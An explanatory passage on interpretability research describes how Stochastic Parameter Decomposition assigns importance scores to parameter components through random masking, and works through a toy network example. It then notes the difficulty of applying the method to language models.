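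*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes a practical way to test which components the model needs for a given input. A small extra network gives each component an importance g between 0 and 1 for that input. Training multiplies each component by a random number between g and 1 and penalises any resulting change in the model's output. It also penalises high importance scores, so a component scores high only if the output depends on it.

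When only x1 is on in the small network, multiplying the cancelling component by any number m from 0 to 1 leaves the output at 1, so the component's importance can be 0. When both inputs are on, the output becomes 2 − 2m², which is correct only when m is 1, so the importance must be 1.

Single weights are hard to interpret partly because their positions depend on the order of the hidden units, and these components avoid that problem. Swapping the two hidden units moves the numbers to different places in the file, but one component still counts and the other still cancels. A component can also include weights from several layers, so it can describe a computation spread across them.

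Both papers tested their methods on small artificial networks whose structure the researchers already knew, and recovered that structure in most cases. Language models are much harder because nobody knows what the right components are or how many to expect. If there are millions, people will have to look up the few that matter for a particular question.
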